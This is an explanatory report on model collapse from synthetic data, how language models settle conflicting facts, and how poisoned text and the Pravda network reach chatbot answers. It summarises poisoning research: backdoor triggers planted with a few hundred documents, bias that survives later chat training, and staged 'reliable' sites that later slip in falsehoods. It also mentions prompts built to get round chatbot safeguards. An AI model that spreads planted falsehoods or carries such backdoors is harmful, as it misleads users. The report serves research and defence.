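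### Different meanings of "collapse"

Training on machine-written text can permanently limit a model's progress even when its error stays bounded. For example, in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' regression, the error never exceeds 1.64 times that of the first model, but it also never approaches zero. Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer and colleagues examined 28 papers and found eight definitions, which fall into three groups.

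| What gets worse | Collapse means that ... |
|---|---|
| Average loss on real data | it rises catastrophically; it rises at all; or it grows without limit |
| Shape of the distribution | variety shrinks toward zero; rare cases disappear; distinct groups of examples disappear or blend together; or models produce things that real data would not contain |
| Value of more data | the loss no longer falls with dataset size as it does for real data |

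Researchers have even disagreed about what a single graph shows. In a 2023 experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had increased, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the plateau as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

Different definitions of collapse also explain why some headlines seem to contradict each other. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) announced that a single data point from the outside world may be enough to prevent collapse, while Dohmatob and colleagues warned that a tiny share of synthetic data can cause it. King's described collapse as a model producing inaccurate gibberish, whereas Dohmatob and colleagues consider a model collapsed if it no longer benefits from more data,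 even if it works well.

Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the average loss is unlikely to grow catastrophically or without limit in practice, but that models will lose some rare cases. Several of them had also worked on the two studies of accumulation, so this is not an independent assessment of that research. One of their arguments is that if a model simply copies the frequencies in its training data, the expected number of generations before every sample is the same item is proportional to the amount of data. They estimate that this would take trillions of models for a web-sized corpus.

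This argument covers only the most extreme form of collapse. The same mathematics gives the fact found in 1 of 10,000 documents a 37 percent chance of disappearing in the first generation. A corpus can lose many rare facts long before its overall variety shrinks noticeably.

### How much fresh human text is enough?

The experiments on accumulation usually keep the original human data but add no new human text. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, studied what happens when each new dataset contains a share α of fresh human data, with the rest coming from the latest model. In their simplified language model, which estimates the probability of each possible next word, the expected squared error *R* follows an exact rule:

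*Rₜ* = (*n*₀/*nₜ*)*R*₀ + ((*nₜ* − 1)/*nₜ*)(1 − α)²*Rₜ*₋₁

The first term is new sampling error, which is smaller for larger datasets. The second is the part of the old error that carries over to the new model. If the dataset is large and its size and α stay constant, the error approaches *R*₀/(1 − (1 − α)²).

| Share of fresh human data | Long-run error, relative to the first model |
|---|---|
| 1% | 50 |
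| 10% | 5.3 |
| 50% | 1.33 |
| 90% | 1.01 |

With datasets of constant size, later models can never be better than the first one, and they are much worse if the share of human data is small. If the datasets grow without limit, the error falls to zero for any constant share of human data above zero, even if the developer cannot tell which text is human. The error still falls to zero if the human share declines toward zero, provided that it declines slowly and the datasets grow fast enough. Without fresh human data, accumulating text cannot make later models better than the first.

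This seems to contradict *Strong Model Collapse*, in which more data does not remove the effect of synthetic examples. But the two papers make different assumptions about where the synthetic text comes from. Bakshi and Chakraborty assume that it always comes from the latest model, so better models produce better synthetic text and the remaining error shrinks each time. Dohmatob and colleagues' main theorem assumes a synthetic source that never improves. The web contains both kinds of text, since people post better text from new models while text from older models stays online.

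The usual way of training, which treats all examples equally, may also make poor use of a corpus that mixes human and synthetic text. In *Learning from Synthetic Data*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) analyzed a learner that estimates an average from all the data collected so far, while a share of each new batch comes from its own previous estimate. If at most half of each batch is synthetic, the squared error falls about as fast as with purely human data, roughly halving each time the number of batches doubles. If 90 percent is synthetic, the number of batches must grow about 32-fold to halve the error. When the synthetic share is high enough, giving the original data extra weight works better than equal weighting. If everything after the first batch is synthetic, ignoring the later batches works better than using them.

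The same threshold of one half appears when a program learns to sort examples into two classes. A standard method, empirical risk minimization, chooses the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. Suppose the previous model labels a certain kind of example wrongly and supplies 60 percent of the new labels. Most of the new labels for these examples will be wrong, so the method tends to keep the old mistake. Amin and colleagues proved that even for a very simple classification problem, the error can stop falling once more than half the labels come from earlier models. They also constructed algorithms whose error approaches zero at any level of contamination, but their proof ignores how much computation the algorithms need, so it does not provide a practical training method for large language models.

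### Models that learn from each other

In most studies, each model trains on text from its own earlier versions, but the web contains text from many companies' models. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, studied several developers who share some public data and each hold some private data. Text from their models goes online, and every developer mixes it with the original data to train the next version of its model.

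The researchers found that a model can learn concepts missing from its own data if another model publishes text about them, a benefit that studies of a single model cannot show. For example, if only one developer licensed a collection of medical textbooks, articles written by its model could pass some of their contents on to competitors' models. The drawback was that the models became more alike on the tasks they shared.

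Models trained on each other's text can also pick up each other's mistakes. Kim and colleagues had already found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. Training on each other's text could make this more common, so a developer who compared several models to catch errors would have less independent evidence. Vu and colleagues' theory concerns linear regression, so it does not predict how quickly shared errors would increase among large language models.

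### Damage that averages hide

Developers mostly track average measures such as loss, which can remain steady while a model gets worse at something specific. If 1 percent of the questions in a test concern rare facts, and a model's accuracy on them falls from 60 to 30 percent, its overall score drops by only 0.3 percentage points.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, looked for such hidden damage in gender bias. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, on 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 professions, then for five rounds on biographies it had generated itself. In one version of the experiment, the model generated them by continuing the first 30 tokens of human biographies; in the other, it wrote new ones after seeing three examples.

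After each round, they gave the model real biographies and asked it to choose between two professions, such as nurse and physician. The gender gap in the table is the difference between how often the model chose the right profession for men and for women. MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, measures general knowledge.

| Round | MMLU, continued biographies | Gender gap | MMLU, new biographies | Gender gap |
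|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 42.0 | 15.8 | 40.6 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 39.5 | 15.4 | 38.8 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 35.5 | 15.9 | 29.2 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 33.8 | 20.4 | 26.9 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 32.1 | 19.4 | 24.6 | 13.5 |

In the first round with continued biographies, the gap grew by 2.7 points while the exam score barely moved, which fits the researchers' claim that bias rises before other signs of collapse appear. The later rounds fit it less well, since the exam score had fallen by more than 6 points by round three. With newly written biographies, the gap returned almost to its starting value while the exam score fell to the level of random guessing. That smaller gap hardly shows that the model became fairer, since it had also become worse at recognizing professions.

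The initial training on human biographies had also raised the gap, from 10.3 to 13.2, about as much as the first synthetic round did. Some of the increase may therefore come from further training on biographies of any kind. The researchers report that perplexity improved from 16.1 to 10.6 over five rounds of continued biographies, but they measured it on each round's own training text. The improvement shows that the generated biographies became easier to predict, but not how well the model predicted human ones.

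### Training that skips predictable words

Besides keeping human data, developers can defend against collapse by changing the training procedure. *ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi et al., 2025, later published in npj Artificial Intelligence) reports that models are more confident when predicting their own text than unseen human text. Ordinary training penalizes a model for every token, and the penalty is larger when the model considered the token less probable. The paper's method, truncated cross-entropy, sets the penalty to zero whenever the model gave the correct token a probability above a chosen threshold. The model then learns mainly from tokens it did not expect, which are less common in synthetic text.

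The method can be used without knowing who wrote a text. According to *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026), it allowed models to tolerate 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapsing, so it delays collapse but does not rule it out. It also does not distinguish correct unexpected words from incorrect ones. A model can assign low probability to both an obscure true date and an invented one, and the method would preserve both.

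### Which setting resembles real pretraining?

Full replacement is the least realistic setting, because developers have kept their older human data. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proved that a simple language model always collapses if it trains only on synthetic data. Unlimited accumulation is closer to practice, since training sets have grown. Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for its first Llama model, 2 trillion for the second and 15 trillion for the third. Vu and colleagues consider accumulation with subsampling the best match, because developers reuse part of their old data, add newly crawled text and have limited computing power. Their evidence comes mostly from older models, because companies have published little about their training data after 2023.

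None of these settings includes everything developers do. Bakshi and Chakraborty's mixture is more realistic in one respect, because new crawls also contain fresh human text. If half of each new dataset were human-written, the long-run error under their formula would be only 1.33 times the initial error, even if the datasets never grew. This figure is not a forecast for large language models, because their errors do not come from sampling alone.

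Developers also add synthetic text on purpose. Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on synthetic "textbooks". Transformer's *Synthetic data is more useful than you think* describes how Stanford researchers trained a Llama model on 52,000 examples generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, for under $600. Unlike in the collapse experiments, the text often comes from a stronger model, which can give the student model new knowledge, and developers select what to keep. Rejecting wrong answers brings in information from outside the model. Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Model Collapse* that even imperfect checks can prevent collapse, although biased selection can speed it up.

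Real pretraining combines retained and new human text, the output of many models, and selected synthetic data. No experiment has reproduced this mix at the scale of a leading model. The existing evidence makes a runaway decline in average performance unlikely, but it is much less reassuring about rare facts and about errors that many models share. Keeping the original documents means later models can still learn rare facts from them, but it doesn't remove shared errors, which remain in the corpus alongside the documents that contradict them.

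## Which version of a disputed fact does a model learn?

When a corpus contains both a false claim and documents that contradict it, what the model learns depends on how the training objective handles the conflict.

### Matching the frequencies in the corpus

In pretraining, a model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose 70 percent of the documents about a battle date it to year A and 30 percent to year B. If the model gives A a probability of *q* and B the rest, its average loss is

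−0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*)

This is lowest when *q* = 0.7, as the table illustrates.

| Probability given to A | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 |

A model that is nearly certain of A does worse than one that treats A and B as equally likely, because it incurs a very large penalty on the documents that give B. The objective rewards the model for reproducing the split between A and B in the corpus, whichever year is correct.

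A user usually sees only one answer. If a chatbot always outputs its most likely answer, it gives A every time, and the other 30 percent never appears in its answers. Its text also changes the next corpus. Suppose the original corpus has 100 documents on the battle and each generation of models adds another 100, all giving A. The share for A rises from 70 to 85 percent after one generation, 90 percent after two and 97 percent after nine. If the models instead sampled answers according to their probabilities, the share would stay at 70 percent on average, although a rare version could still disappear by chance.

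The 70 percent is also an average over different kinds of text. If half of the documents are news articles, 90 percent of which say A, and half are forum posts, 50 percent of which say A, the overall share is 70 percent. A well-trained model would give A a probability of 0.9 after a passage that reads like news and 0.5 after one that reads like a forum post. This may be one reason models changed their stance on political questions when researchers reworded the questions.

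Some direct evidence suggests that both versions remain inside a model. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) continued pretraining four models on biographies of fictional people, half of whom had two biographies that disagreed on one fact, such as their university. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the researchers read off a provisional prediction at each one. In GPT-2 XL, these predictions became steadily more certain until about layer 40 of 48. They then became uncertain again if the model had been trained on both versions, but not if it had been trained on only one.

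Attention layers combine information from earlier words. The researchers also replaced the output of one such layer with that from a model trained on only one version of the fact. At the layer where this worked best, the replacement switched the answer in 21 to 67 percent of cases for artificial conflicts, depending on the model, and in 14 to 43 percent for real disputed or changing facts. The artificial conflicts may therefore have been unusually easy to locate.

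### Scattered errors and consistent ones

Frequency matching predicts a tie when the true and false versions are equally common. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this prediction on mathematics, where a program can verify every answer. He generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared in the corpus twice, once with a correct derivation and once with an incorrect one. The errors were random in one version of the corpus, while in the other, all the errors for a given type of problem followed a single false rule.

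Previous studies usually compared the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer. This favors the correct answer whenever errors can take several forms. Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong but cannot predict which of ten possible errors will appear. It might give the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.05. The correct answer would have the higher probability in every comparison, although the model had only reproduced how often each answer occurs.

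Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of every wrong completion that his error generator could produce, an average of 12 per problem, and calculated

share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + total *P*(false))

The training data contained one correct and one false solution to each problem, so a model that exactly matched those frequencies would score 50 percent, however many forms the errors could take. The reported results are averages over four models of each size, each trained from scratch.

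| Parameters | Random errors | Consistent false rule | Consistent rule, completions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct answer had a modest advantage over random errors. Comparing it with the one error in the corpus, as is usual, would have given 77.6 percent and made the excess over 50 percent look three times as large.

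The smaller models scored low partly because they spread some probability over strings that never appeared in training, so their low scores do not mean that they favored false answers. On a related corpus with no errors, the smallest model gave the correct answer only 64.1 percent probability, while the largest gave it 99.7 percent. Against a consistent false rule, the correct answer had no advantage at any model size. Most of the remaining shortfall below 50 percent arose because the false completions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to receive more probability.

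In a second corpus, problems recurred often, and each appearance was either correct or incorrect. There, the advantage over random errors was already 7.6 points at 12 million parameters and 9.4 at 86 million. In a further test of models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct answer received 54.5 to 56.8 percent against random errors and 49.3 to 50.7 percent against a consistent rule. The advantage over random errors therefore persisted in larger models but did not clearly grow.

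The difference also appeared when the models wrote their own solutions. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8 percent of test problems, compared with 35.5 percent for those trained with a consistent false rule. Both groups had seen the same proportion of wrong solutions.

### The compression account

The paper's title refers to compression, which may explain which version a model learns. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, since predictable text needs fewer bits to store. According to the minimum description length principle, the best theory of a dataset minimizes the combined length of the theory and the data encoded with its help. One rule of arithmetic covers all the correct answers, whereas random errors have to be memorized one by one. But a consistent false rule is about as short as the true one, so compression doesn't favor the true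 one.

If compression were the mechanism, more complicated false rules should do worse. Krestnikov tested false rules that added one of *L* stored numbers to a product, with *L* from 1 to 64. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share should have risen with the rule's complexity, but it was 55.6 percent for the simplest rule and 51.3 percent for the most complicated. In the first version of the paper, he had also argued that a mixture of several false rules was harder to learn than one. Adding a second rule raised the correct answer's win rate in pairwise comparisons from 47 to 79 percent, but its share of the total probability stayed at about 48 percent. He now treats compression as the motivation for the experiments and no longer claims that they measured it.

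The simplest rule in that test was an exception to the main finding, because the correct answer beat it at every model size even though it was perfectly consistent. The rule corrupted only the first multiplication in a derivation and left the later steps correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for why it did worse than the other consistent rules.

Predictability fits the results better than length does. In the larger models, he kept the set of possible errors the same and changed the rule for choosing one for each problem. When the rule depended on the last digit of a number in the problem, the models could learn it, and the correct answer's share fell to between 43 and 45 percent. When it depended on a calculation that the models failed to learn, the share stayed above 50 percent. Even with the learnable rule, the correct answer remained more probable than the particular error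 in the corpus. The lower share might mean that the models had moved toward the false system, or only that they had become less sure of the arithmetic.

### Organized falsehoods

A coordinated campaign repeats one false version of a fact, while independent mistakes produce many. Suppose 40 of 100 documents give the correct year for a battle and 60 give a wrong one. If the wrong documents are split evenly among six years, a model that matches these frequencies gives each wrong year a 10 percent probability and the correct year 40 percent, so it outputs the correct year. If all 60 agree on one wrong year, it outputs that year. Krestnikov removed the effect of splitting from his measure because it does not show that a model favors the truth. Splitting still helps a user who sees only the most likely answer, but a coordinated campaign removes that benefit.

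When errors are consistent, small differences in their frequency greatly affect which version a model favors. When 60 percent of the solutions in Krestnikov's corpus followed the false rule, the models favored it in 72 percent of comparisons. At 80 percent, they favored it in 90 percent.

The 9-point advantage may not extend to historical or political facts. Learning the correct rule for multiplication helps a model predict the answers to new problems because it can work out each product from the numbers in the question, but it cannot work out the year of a battle this way. Related facts, such as the ages of the generals, could still give the truth some advantage, but the mathematics experiments did not measure this.

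Krestnikov also trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs mixed with copies in which he had consistently replaced names, such as "France" with "Japan" and "Paris" with "Tokyo". The models favored the original paragraph in only 46 to 49 percent of comparisons. This setup was unusually favorable to the falsehood because the replacements covered the whole corpus, making the false version as consistent as the real one. Someone who spreads a false claim about vaccines cannot rewrite all the medical literature that conflicts with it. The experiments show that pretraining does not necessarily filter out a consistent falsehood, but they used artificial errors and models of up to 3 billion parameters, so they do not establish how often the largest models adopt real errors.

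### Style and source labels in training

Cues about where a text comes from also affect which version a model learns. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on biographies of 1,000 fictional people. Each person had five biographies in one style and five in another, and the facts conflicted between the two styles. The model favored the newspaper version over the novel version in 63.9 percent of tests and over the social media version in 60.7 percent. It favored correctly spelled biographies over misspelled ones in 59.5 percent. It still favored the newspaper version when the test sentences were written like a novel, so it was not just matching their style.

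The researchers suspected that models favor styles that usually agree with the rest of their training data. To test this, they attributed biographies to two groups of invented newspapers. For some people, they added neutral biographies, most of which agreed with the first group. The model then favored the first group's version even for other people, for whom the training data included only one biography from each group. When both groups had equal support, the model favored neither. The same method could reverse the existing preference for newspapers over novels.

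Agreement with other text is often a reasonable sign of reliability, but it can be manufactured. A group of websites could publish many accurate, uncontroversial articles so that a model is more likely to learn a falsehood they publish later. The experiment suggests this can work in fine-tuning, but nobody has shown that it works on a model trained on the whole web.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found a similar effect with meaningless labels. They fine-tuned a model on statements linking made-up names to famous people, with each statement starting with one of two random strings. One string marked statements that always agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the data, and the other marked statements that never did. When the model later trained on new statements, it learned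 more from those with the reliable string. The effect was small and first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters. In one test, the model did even better with a string it had never seen than with the reliable one, which the researchers could not explain.

In ordinary pretraining, a page may not mention its source, and some developers have experimented with adding it. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method that puts each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before the text for the first 90 percent of pretraining. The last 10 percent uses plain text so that the finished model also works without the label. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the benchmark results of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, and that labels for quality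 or topic made no noticeable difference.

In a synthetic test in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), junk text reduced the amount of knowledge a model stored by a factor of 20. Putting a special token before the useful text cut that reduction to a factor of 2, even without any explanation of what the token meant.

These pretraining results show how efficiently a model learns, but not which of two conflicting sources it will follow. In principle, a model could use the address to learn that one site published A and another published B, instead of averaging them. It might still answer with the average when a question doesn't name a source. A domain name also would not distinguish the CDC's statements on vaccines and autism before November 2025 from those after, since both came from the same site.

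### Sources in the prompt

In other experiments, researchers give a trained model conflicting documents and ask it a question about them. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models with 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products. The sources were also fictional, so the models could not rely on what they had learned about real newspapers or agencies. For each pair, the researchers measured how much adding the source's name changed the probability of an answer.

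Government agencies had the most influence, followed by newspapers, then individual people and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models favored both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. All the models tended to favor newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers.

Repetition could reverse the models' ranking of sources. When the researchers showed one table of facts from a government agency and two identical tables from a single social media user, all the models favored the social media version. The repetition shifted their preferences by an average of 30 percentage points, compared with 34 when the two tables came from different users. Naming two users above a single table shifted them by only 6 points. The number of times the text appeared therefore had much more effect than the number of independent sources. This is a weakness for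 any chatbot that retrieves several copies of the same story, such as one republished by the pro-Russian Pravda network.

Telling the models to judge credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Combining additional training with instructions about credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79 percent in one small model.

Other tests found that models use source information poorly. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), no model consistently chose the more trustworthy of two conflicting sources. Llama models favored whichever source came first, while GPT-4o often favored the last. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models changed their answers slightly more in response to a source's popularity than to its reliability. When models first rated the sources themselves, the changes in their answers correlated fairly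 well with their own ratings (0.46) but hardly at all with measured reliability (0.09). Much of the problem was therefore that the ratings were wrong. Larger and newer models were better at recognizing true claims but not at recognizing reliable sources.

A model's preference for government sources in a prompt does not show that government websites have more influence in pretraining. In a prompt, the model can compare two labeled documents without any change to its parameters, whereas in pretraining the documents may be billions of words apart and each one changes the parameters slightly. A model could learn from its corpus that people usually believe official sources, and apply this pattern to a prompt, even if official documents had no special effect on the facts it learned.

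### How often a fact must appear

The number of documents matters as well as their proportions, because models often fail to learn facts they have rarely seen. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight models on Wikipedia and counted the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as an aircraft and its manufacturer. The models correctly answered 79 to 89 percent of multiple-choice questions about facts with at least 1,024 such sentences, but only 26 to 33 percent of those about facts with fewer.

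Searching for exact names misses sentences that use a nickname or a pronoun. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) therefore labeled these indirect mentions too across English Wikipedia, then trained 12 models on it. The best predictor of whether a model could recall a fact was the number of passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer. This was a better predictor than the number of mentions of either one alone or the popularity of their Wikipedia pages. Larger models were better at recalling facts found in at least 100 passages, but size helped little with rarer ones.

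Frequency did not fully explain which facts a model learned. A model with a billion parameters, tested at regular intervals, had learned some facts that appeared in ten or fewer passages and forgotten others that appeared in more than a thousand. For common facts, correct recall was associated with passages that used full names.

Wikipedia contains relatively few contradictions, so these experiments do not show which side of a dispute a model learns. In a test that comes closer, the researchers put a false statement in the prompt, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital. The model repeated the false answer more often when the subject and the true answer had rarely appeared together in training. If the same holds for false text in the corpus, falsehoods about obscure subjects should be easier to spread than those about well-known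 ones.

### How little false text can change a model

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models on true and false statements about 52 well-known facts. When 10 percent of the statements were false, the models favored the false answer for 5 to 9 percent of questions. That share rose to 27 to 33 percent when half the statements were false, and to more than 55 percent when at least 90 percent were. About a quarter to a third of responses matched neither answer, so at an even split the true answers had only a small lead. The models' prior knowledge of these facts gave them little protection. Individual answers often stayed stable for a long time and then switched suddenly.

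This corpus contained only statements about the chosen facts. In a real corpus, false text about any one subject is a tiny fraction of the total, but it can still affect what a model generates. In a 2025 study in Nature Medicine, Alber and colleagues found that a model was more likely to generate medically harmful text when medical misinformation made up 0.001 percent of its training tokens, according to *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, 0.001 percent would be 59 million tokens.

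Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, questioned whether the percentage of planted documents in the training data is the right measure. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and gave the larger ones proportionally more ordinary text. A few hundred planted documents changed the behavior of all the models about equally, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

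The planted documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase, not to hold a false belief about the world. Ordinary documents did not contain the phrase, so adding more of them gave the models no examples of a different response to it. A false claim about vaccines, however, has to compete with all the other documents about vaccines, and a larger corpus usually has more of these. The finding of a near-constant number of planted documents may therefore not apply to well-covered subjects. It is more worrying for subjects that hardly anyone else has written about.

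Planted text can also influence answers without a trigger. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports that such text biased models' comparisons of facts and products, and that the bias survived the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. The experiments did not establish a minimum amount of text that would work for any claim.

How much a model seems to have changed depends on the test. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements about capital cities, such as that Berlin is the capital of France. With 1,000 statements per country, the models favored the false capital in at least 95.8 percent of direct tests. The researchers also tested the models with a game in which each model answered yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, and a fixed program used the answers to pick a capital. The program picked the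 false one in only 2.7 to 21.3 percent of games. With fewer statements, some models still favored the true capital when asked directly, but their answers in the game led to the false one.

They also studied a falsehood that circulated about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people for fire-related offenses, but had charged only 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. After training on text that included 100 passages from the false posts, models mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Some models no longer gave the inflated number but still repeated the story about arrests, so a fact-checker who looked only for "183" would have missed it.

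## Do planted falsehoods reach chatbots' answers?

In those experiments, researchers chose the false text and trained the models on it themselves. Outside the laboratory, the best-documented source of planted text is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material.

### The Pravda network

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, describes the network in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The network began in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It copies material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers onto sites aimed at 49 countries, and writes nothing original. Viginum, a French government agency, traced it to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. NewsGuard cites an estimate that the network publishes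 20,273 articles every 48 hours, or about 3.6 million a year. NewsGuard has found 207 provably false claims among them.

Few people read these sites. One English-language site had 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for RT, the Russian state broadcaster. Resilience Media describes the pages as clunky, mistranslated and hard to navigate. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (February 2025) that the network appears to exist to flood large language models (LLMs) with pro-Kremlin content. The group called this tactic "LLM grooming".

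A small audience is weak evidence of intent, since automated copying takes little effort and an operator may have tried to attract readers and failed. NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a roundtable there in January 2025 that "we can actually change worldwide AI" by spreading Russian narratives. But Dougan is known for his own fake local news sites, so his remark does not establish what Pravda's operators want.

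The evidence of intent is stronger for a different Russian operation. Bloomberg's *Russia’s Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality* reported on 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a private Russian company. The files contain plans for Wikipedia-style sites, media outlets and fake think tanks to influence people and chatbots. According to osna.fm's *Russia Expands Covert Influence Operations Against Germany, Targeting Media and Elections*, one planned database of more than 200,000 pages was meant partly to train AI systems. Thomas Rid, a disinformation expert at Johns Hopkins University, said he assumes the leak is genuine.

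### Two routes into an answer

Planted text can reach a chatbot's answer through pretraining or through retrieval. With retrieval, a chatbot may repeat a claim from a Pravda page that the model never saw in training. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), points out that a developer can block a website from search results at any time, but would have to retrain a model to remove what it had learned from the site.

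Dates can sometimes show whether a chatbot got a claim from pretraining or from search. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, which they had not. Four said yes, and one cited a Pravda article dated February 20, 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its results. Pretraining normally ends months before a model's release, so the chatbot almost certainly found the article through search.

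For older claims, researchers could ask the same model the same neutral question with search turned off. If it still repeated the falsehood, pretraining would be the more likely route. They would also need to ask about false claims that nobody had published, because models sometimes confirm claims that were not in their training data. The two best-known audits of Pravda's influence did neither, so they cannot show how much the network has affected pretraining.

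### Why one audit found 33 percent and another 5 percent

NewsGuard's March 2025 audit tested chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study in a Harvard journal, reports a separate audit from the next month that found far fewer false answers.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
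| Chatbots | 10 | 4 (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Grok) |
| Questions | 15 claims, each asked in 3 styles | 13 prompts, each entered 4 times in Manchester and 4 times in Bern |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated or supported the false claim | 33.6% | 5% |
| Linked to Pravda sites | 12.4% | 8% |

The two audits differ much less in how often chatbots linked to Pravda than in how often they gave false answers. The chatbots may therefore have encountered the network about equally often, and most of the gap in false answers may be due to the prompts and the scoring.

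A third of NewsGuard's prompts, 150 in all, were "malign", meaning they tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards. The audit recorded 151 false answers. Because the published percentages combine all three prompt styles, malign prompts could in principle account for nearly all of these, but NewsGuard's examples include false answers to other prompts too. Six of the ten chatbots accepted the premise of "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", although Trump's social network had never been available in Ukraine.

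Alyukov and colleagues took five of their prompts from NewsGuard's report. Three more concerned claims that major media had widely debunked, and the other five closely followed obscure Pravda stories. Including the widely debunked claims probably lowered the overall rate.

The two audits also scored answers differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a false claim as fact or with only a warning to be cautious. Alyukov and colleagues counted it only if the chatbot confirmed the claim. An answer that repeated a false story with advice to check it could therefore count as misinformation under NewsGuard's rule but not under theirs.

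Neither percentage is a good estimate for chatbots in general. The 416 answers came from only 13 prompts, and three of the four chatbots gave nearly the same answers each time. Gemini produced 14 of the 21 false answers. The companies also had several weeks to respond to NewsGuard's report before the second audit.

NewsGuard's figure does not show that Pravda caused the false answers. Only 56 answers linked to the network, and some of those debunked the claim, so at least 95 of the 151 false answers contained no such link. Two of the chatbots never cited sources, which may explain some of the missing links. But Pravda copies its stories from elsewhere, so a chatbot could have found the same claims on other sites.

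### Data voids or manipulation?

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references to Pravda mainly to data voids, which are subjects with so few reliable pages that unreliable ones dominate search results. They reasoned that if grooming had succeeded, chatbots would refer to Pravda in answers to all kinds of questions. But 14 of the 34 answers with Pravda links were responses to NewsGuard's prompts, and the other 20 were responses to the obscure ones. None of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims linked to Pravda. They argue that a user would receive a false answer only by asking a very specific question about a poorly covered topic, and only if the chatbot's safeguards also failed.

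Only four of the 34 answers with Pravda links used them to support a falsehood. Of the other 30, about two-thirds warned that the claim was unverified or came from a disinformation campaign, while a third presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", which could mislead a reader even though the study did not count it as support.

The case for NewsGuard's reading is that people can deliberately create data voids and fill them. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) gives the example of Jepp Hansen, a supposed Danish F-16 instructor whom Russian state media reported killed in a strike on Ukraine in January 2025. Denmark's military denied that any such instructor existed, but multiple chatbots repeated the story. Reporters do not cover events that never happened, so the first pages about an invented event usually come from the people who invented it. Sadeghi co-wrote NewsGuard's report,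 and the company sells AI developers a product for blocking such claims, but the example does not depend on her judgment of the overall threat.

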